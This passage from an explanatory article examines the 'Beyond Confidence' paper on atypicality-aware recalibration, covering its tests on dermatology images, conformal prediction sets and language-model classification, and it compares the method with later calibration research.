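The researchers also tested whether AAR could help a medical classifier across skin tones without being given anyone's skin tone. They used Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 clinical images from two online atlases. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) collected the images in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* and labelled them on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin. The set has 7,755 images of types 1 and 2 but only 2,168 of types 5 and 6.

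Yuksekgonul and his co-authors trained a small classifier on top of ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 and ResNet34 networks to sort skin images into nine kinds of condition. In each of ten random splits, they used half of the images for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. They compared AAR with ordinary temperature scaling and with a version that fits a separate temperature to each skin-tone group. Because this version uses the skin-tone labels, they expected its performance to be close to an upper limit.

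AAR did better than both. It was more accurate in its worst group (0.69) than the other methods were in their best (0.63). Its worst ECE, 0.072, was close to their best, 0.062. The researchers suggest that the skin-tone groups may have been too small to calibrate separately. The calibration set had 1,950 images of types 1 and 2, 1,509 of types 3 and 4, 555 of types 5 and 6, and 131 of unknown type.

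Small groups can't explain the accuracy result, though. The skin-tone method only adjusts temperatures, so it couldn't have improved accuracy even with unlimited data. AAR could have done so through its class scores. Of the 16,577 images, 10,886 show inflammatory conditions, so always predicting "inflammatory" would be right 66% of the time. That is higher than the other methods' accuracy on their best group and only three points below AAR's accuracy on its worst. The researchers used the training script of Groh and colleagues, who describe sampling rare conditions more often. If the researchers kept this sampling, the classifier would have underestimated common conditions, and the class scores could raise accuracy just by restoring the real frequencies.

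That correction would be legitimate, but it wouldn't depend on atypicality. It could also make the classifier less likely to predict rare conditions such as melanoma, which has 573 images. The paper reports accuracy by skin tone, not by condition, so it's unclear whether this happened.

The labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 504 images, a dermatologist judged 69.0% to be clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% to be mislabelled. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) notes that this check covered only about 3% of the dataset. Guestrin and his co-authors present their work as a case study and say it needs more verification to establish which groups benefit and whether the finding generalises.

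### Prediction sets

The researchers build their prediction sets with conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to decide how many labels to include. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label, and the user chooses a target for it, such as 95%.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) rank the classes by probability and add up the probabilities from the top. Each calibration example's score is the running total at its true label. If the four classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and the third is correct, the score is 0.95. The threshold is roughly the 95th percentile of these scores, and the set for a new input contains every label whose running total is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, this example would get two labels. Regularised APS (RAPS) adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, because small probabilities are noisy. This makes the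 sets much smaller.

Both methods promise 95% coverage only on average over all inputs. The atypicality-aware versions divide inputs into six bands by confidence and six by atypicality, and fit a separate threshold in each of the 36 groups. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, *Beyond Confidence* reports that this cut the average APS set from 21.3 labels to 15.6. With RAPS, the average rose from 4.2 to 9.1. (The group-by-group figures imply about 6 labels for plain RAPS, so 4.2 looks too low.) In return, coverage became more even. This is the coverage before the change, in percent, for the most typical and most atypical sixths of images:

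| Confidence | APS, typical | APS, atypical | RAPS, typical | RAPS, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.45 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 80.6 |
| 0.45–0.69 | 96.1 | 93.9 | 97.6 | 92.2 |
| 0.69–0.89 | 95.8 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 94.4 |
| 0.89–0.97 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| 0.97–1.00 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 95.6 |
| Highest sixth | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.7 |

RAPS falls short of 95% coverage mainly where confidence is low. If the shortfalls are added up over all 36 groups, with equal weight for each, the lowest confidence band accounts for 92% of the total and the most atypical sixth for only 29%. Atypicality still matters within the lowest band, where coverage drops by 14 points from typical to atypical images. But that band spans confidences from 0 to 0.45, so some of the drop may occur because its atypical images have lower confidence than its typical ones. Fixing the shortfall also increases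 the number of labels for the least confident, most atypical images from about 11 each to 62. Sets that large reflect the model's uncertainty but don't help a user much.

The APS results are better evidence for atypicality. At confidences between 0.89 and 0.97, coverage falls from 95.5% for typical images to 89.5% for atypical ones. The separate thresholds raise coverage for the atypical images to 95.0% by enlarging the average set from 1.9 labels to 10.3. The researchers didn't test thresholds based on confidence alone. Six such thresholds would probably fix much of the RAPS shortfall, but they couldn't close the APS gap between typical and atypical images, because they would treat all images in the same confidence band alike.

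## Use on language models and how the paper was received

An image classifier needs an extra estimator to measure how rare a picture is, but a language model already assigns a probability to any text. It processes the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. *Beyond Confidence* sums the negative logs of these probabilities over the whole prompt and uses the total as the prompt's atypicality:

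$$a(x) = -\log P(x) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For example, in a dataset of news articles, a report that Delta Air Lines might file for bankruptcy scores 171.50, which puts it among the most typical 1%. An article about a rich Houston tennis host nicknamed Mattress Mack scores 353.45 and is among the most atypical 6%.

### Results on three tasks

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this measure on Alpaca-7B, a version of the language model LLaMA that Guestrin and others at Stanford had trained to follow instructions. The model sorted news articles into four topics (AG News), questions into six types by the kind of answer they need (TREC), and film reviews into positive and negative (IMDB). The prompts contained the task and the text but no solved examples.

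The researchers computed confidence by applying the softmax to only the model's scores for the first token of each label. If the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.03 and "Negative" 0.01, with the other 0.96 spread over words that aren't labels, its confidence in "Positive" is 0.75. This number measures the model's preference among the labels and doesn't reflect how likely it was to answer with a label.

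These are the results before any correction, with the prompts in four equal groups by atypicality:

| Task | Measure | Most typical quarter | Second | Third | Most atypical quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Accuracy | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.580 |
| AG News | ECE | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| TREC | Accuracy | 0.744 | 0.680 | 0.592 | 0.544 |
| TREC | ECE | 0.139 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.207 |
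| IMDB | Accuracy | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| IMDB | ECE | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.063 |

Accuracy falls with each quarter in all three tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises steadily only on IMDB, while on AG News it dips in the middle and on TREC it peaks in the third quarter.

The TREC pattern may be mostly noise. The TREC test set has 500 questions, so each quarter has 125, and an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. The drop in ECE from 0.238 to 0.207 is smaller than that. The paper lists standard errors of 0.000 for TREC and AG News, but those tasks used fixed calibration and test sets, so repeating the experiment couldn't measure the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

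The table also can't show whether atypicality adds any information beyond confidence. Testing that would require comparing prompts with the same confidence, as the researchers did for an image classifier.

### Where the accuracy gains come from

Atypicality-aware recalibration produced large gains on all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced content-free calibration, the main competing method. The ECE columns give the lowest and highest values among the four quarters.

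| Task | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, content-free | Accuracy, AAR | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, content-free | ECE, AAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.165–0.202 | 0.413–0.452 | 0.027–0.070 |
| TREC | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.139–0.238 | 0.286–0.528 | 0.067–0.150 |
| IMDB | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.023–0.063 | 0.110–0.141 | 0.009–0.021 |

Content-free calibration tries to remove a language model's bias towards certain labels. It replaces the article or review with something meaningless, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and records the probability of each label. If the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.6 and "Negative" 0.4 when there is no review, that preference can't come from the text. The method then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the meaningless one. A review with probabilities of 0.55 for positive and 0.45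 for negative gets scores of 0.92 and 1.13, so the prediction changes to negative.

This division affects the ranking of the labels in the same way as adding a class score of $-\log P_{\text{content-free}}(y)$ in the AAR formula. The two methods therefore correct the same kind of bias, but AAR learns its class scores from labelled examples, while content-free calibration estimates them from a few meaningless inputs. On AG News and TREC, those estimates were bad enough to make the model less accurate. AAR's advantage could come entirely from its use of labelled examples.

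Because temperature scaling can't change predictions, AAR was the only method in the comparison that both used labels and could change accuracy. As long as the atypicality-dependent multiplier stays positive, the accuracy gains also require the class scores. As with images, "Beyond Confidence" reports no test of the class scores alone. AAR's gain on IMDB grows from 4 points in the most typical quarter to 13 in the most atypical, but a fixed class score would also tend to help more where accuracy is low, because there are more errors to correct.

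Another problem with the calibration comparison is that the baseline divides the model's probabilities by the content-free values and then applies a softmax, as if the results came from raw scores. With two labels and no bias to correct, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are each divided by 0.5 to give 1.98 and 0.02, which the softmax turns into 0.88 and 0.12. The softmax can itself create calibration error, so the baseline's high ECE is weak evidence of how much atypicality helps.

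AAR needs few labels in principle, since it fits only seven numbers for AG News, nine for TREC and five for IMDB. However, a developer who fits it to one collection of reviews may get a smaller benefit on another. The researchers found that fitting AAR on IMDB's validation reviews gave significantly worse calibration than splitting the test set, so they used half of the test reviews for fitting and the other half for evaluation.

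### Prompt length

Every token adds to a prompt's atypicality, so long prompts tend to score higher than short ones. A 100-token text whose tokens each have probability 0.1 scores 230. A 40-token text whose tokens each have probability 0.01 scores only 184, although its wording is far more surprising.

A common alternative is to average over tokens. Cohere's developer documentation page *Likelihood* defines "likelihood" as the average log-likelihood per token, which typically lies between −15 and 0. Scores of 171.50 and 353.45 are far too large to be averages of this kind. The usage instructions for the *Beyond Confidence* code also negate the prompt's log-likelihood without dividing by the prompt's length. Before fitting AAR, the researchers subtract the mean atypicality and divide by the standard deviation, but this rescales all prompts in the same way, so it doesn't remove the effect of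 length.

The measure depends on more than length. The two news articles above have about 30 words each, yet one scores twice as high as the other. The higher-scoring article contains unusual names and stray character codes, which are hard to predict and may also split into more tokens.

The problem is probably worst on IMDB, where some reviews are a few sentences long and others approach the researchers' 512-token limit. IMDB is also the only task on which ECE rises steadily with atypicality. Long reviews may be harder to classify because they mix praise and criticism, even if the training data contained similar ones. Dividing by length would help separate the two explanations, as would a version of AAR that used token count instead of atypicality.

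All three tasks have a fixed list of answers. When a model writes freely, it has no such list to score or compute confidence over. Guestrin and his co-authors leave text generation to future work.

### Atypicality during training

Liu and colleagues took up the idea of treating typical and atypical inputs differently in at least one later paper, *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024). They cite *Beyond Confidence* for the definition of atypical examples and use typicality to change how a network trains, but they don't test AAR.

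Liu and colleagues also define atypical examples more broadly than *Beyond Confidence* does, as ones that differ from most others and often lie near the boundary between classes. Their example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse", which a network classifies as a horse with 95% confidence. *Beyond Confidence* treats ambiguity and rarity as separate reasons for doubt, and an image halfway between two classes can be quite typical by its measure.

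Liu and colleagues think that forcing a network to fit such labels teaches it to be overconfident. They start from the fact that a network's scores form a vector with a length and a direction. Training can reduce the loss either by turning the vector towards the correct class or by making it longer, and a longer vector means higher confidence even if the direction stays the same. An earlier method, LogitNorm, replaces the length with a constant. Typicalness-Aware Learning replaces it with a number that depends on the example's typicality $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1:

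$$T(\tau) = T_{\min} + (1-\tau)(T_{\max} - T_{\min})$$

The values of $T$ run from 10 for the most typical examples to 100 for the least. A larger $T$ weakens the pressure to fit atypical examples during training, although in a finished model it would raise their confidence. Suppose there are two classes and the direction favours the correct one by 0.1. At $T = 10$, the correct class gets a probability of 0.73, so the loss is still 0.31 and the network keeps adjusting. At $T = 100$, the probability is 0.99995, so the loss is already close to zero. The full method mixes this loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which gets more weight for atypical examples.

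To measure typicality, Liu and colleagues reduce each image's features to their mean and variance. They then take the distance from these two numbers to the closest match among up to 20,000 correctly classified training images. They also tried nearest-neighbour distance and Gaussian mixtures, the two kinds of measure in *Beyond Confidence*, but neither improved the results.

They score the method on failure detection, which requires correct predictions to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Their main metric lets the classifier decline the inputs it is least confident about, records the error rate on the rest, and averages this over all possible shares of declined inputs. They multiply the result by 1,000, and lower is better. These are the scores of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, first on ordinary test images and then with an equal number of street-number photographs mixed in, which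 the classifier should always decline:

| Training method | CIFAR-100 only | With street numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8 | 376.4 |
| Typicalness-Aware Learning | 90.6 | 347.7 |
| FMFP, an earlier method | 69.8 | 345.4 |
| Both combined | 73.2 | 320.7 |

Adding Typicalness-Aware Learning to FMFP helped with the street numbers but made the score on ordinary images slightly worse. The same happened with the two other convolutional networks in the comparison. The addition therefore helped only with rejecting images from outside the training classes, while *Beyond Confidence* is mainly about rare images inside them. On ImageNet, Typicalness-Aware Learning alone improved a ResNet50's score on ordinary images from 72.7 to 64.7, with almost no change in accuracy.

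These results support the general idea that typical and atypical examples need different treatment, but they don't show that treating them differently improves calibration. A network can rank its predictions perfectly and still report the wrong probabilities. The finished model also doesn't compute typicality. It gives the user a single confidence value, based on the direction of the score vector, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that confidence alone was not enough.

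### Later calibration methods

Among other researchers' corrections for text, the closest to AAR is in Gasparin and Detommaso's *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models* (2024). Their method adjusts a text classifier's confidence according to how far a new input lies from the training set. Like AAR, it works on a model that has already been trained. They report better calibration on familiar data and more robustness to changes such as spelling mistakes, which simpler corrections handle badly. Measuring distance to the training set also avoids the sum over tokens that makes prompt likelihood depend so directly on length.

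*DATS* (Serra and Buettner, 2025) applies a similar idea to image models that learn new classes in stages. Such models tend to forget earlier classes and are most confident about the latest ones, so a single temperature suits neither group. DATS makes the temperature a linear function of distance from the latest classes. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average ECE over all stages from 35.6% to 7.6%, while the best single-temperature method reached 9.6%. That method also worsened calibration on the latest classes by 7 points, whereas DATS improved it by about 1.

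DATS uses distances between whole classes, not between an input and the training data, so its results don't test AAR. It also doesn't cite *Beyond Confidence*. Serra and Buettner chose class distances because, they argue, a separate distance for each example would add noise and hide the broader differences between classes. If that also holds outside their setting, a correction based on each input's atypicality may need a large calibration set to work well.

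Temperature can also vary by input without measuring how rare the input is. In *Adaptive Temperature Scaling with Conformal Prediction*, Kotelevskii, Moulines and colleagues (2025) first build a prediction set for each input with a target coverage, such as 90%. They then choose the temperature that makes the probabilities in the set add up to 0.9. In the basic version of this method, every input whose set has one label gets a confidence of exactly 0.9, typical or not.

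On CIFAR-100, their best variant had an ECE of 3.7%, against 29.1% for temperature scaling. But they had first distorted the model's probabilities to make it overconfident on a third of the classes and underconfident on another third. No single temperature can correct both errors, so the result is weak evidence of how much an adaptive temperature helps on an ordinary model. Kotelevskii and colleagues don't cite *Beyond Confidence* either, but they warn that earlier adaptive methods can overfit small calibration sets.

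Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, observe that it has been hard for more complex methods to beat temperature scaling consistently, and suggest that this is because one parameter rarely overfits. Their method transforms the scores more flexibly but ignores where the input lies relative to the training data. It doesn't build on *Beyond Confidence*. AAR's temperature has only three parameters, so overfitting is less of a concern than for methods that train a second network, but its class scores can still overfit when there are many classes and few examples of each.

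### An objection to classifier embeddings

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, challenge the use of a classifier's embeddings to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these may not show whether an input belongs to any of them. In their example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other because it has a feature that distinguishes the two. They argue that bigger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't solve this, because the classifier was trained to tell its classes apart, not to detect unfamiliar inputs.

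This objection applies to both embedding estimators in *Beyond Confidence*, since neither can detect what the embedding leaves out. For example, an unusual skin lesion could get a low atypicality score because it shares a few features with a common condition.

Li and colleagues also object that a large distance in embedding space doesn't mean that an input comes from outside the training distribution. This matters much less for atypicality than for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because atypicality is supposed to be high for rare inputs within the distribution too. Recalibration only requires the estimator to predict where confidence and accuracy diverge. It can do that for some inputs while missing others, so the objection limits what atypicality can detect but doesn't rule out the gains measured on ImageNet.

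The argument largely doesn't apply to prompt likelihood, because a language model learns to predict the text itself, including details that don't help to tell one label from another. In this respect, the language-model version is better suited to measuring rarity than the image version, provided the score doesn't mostly reflect length.

### Releasing estimators with models

For language models, releasing an atypicality estimator could be as simple as giving users the probabilities of the tokens in their prompts. Cohere similarly describes its likelihood score as a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, but doesn't present it as a guide to when the model's answers are reliable. The researchers' public code repository, which includes an estimator for image classifiers, had attracted little visible interest by April 2025, when it had 12 stars and 3 copies made by other users.
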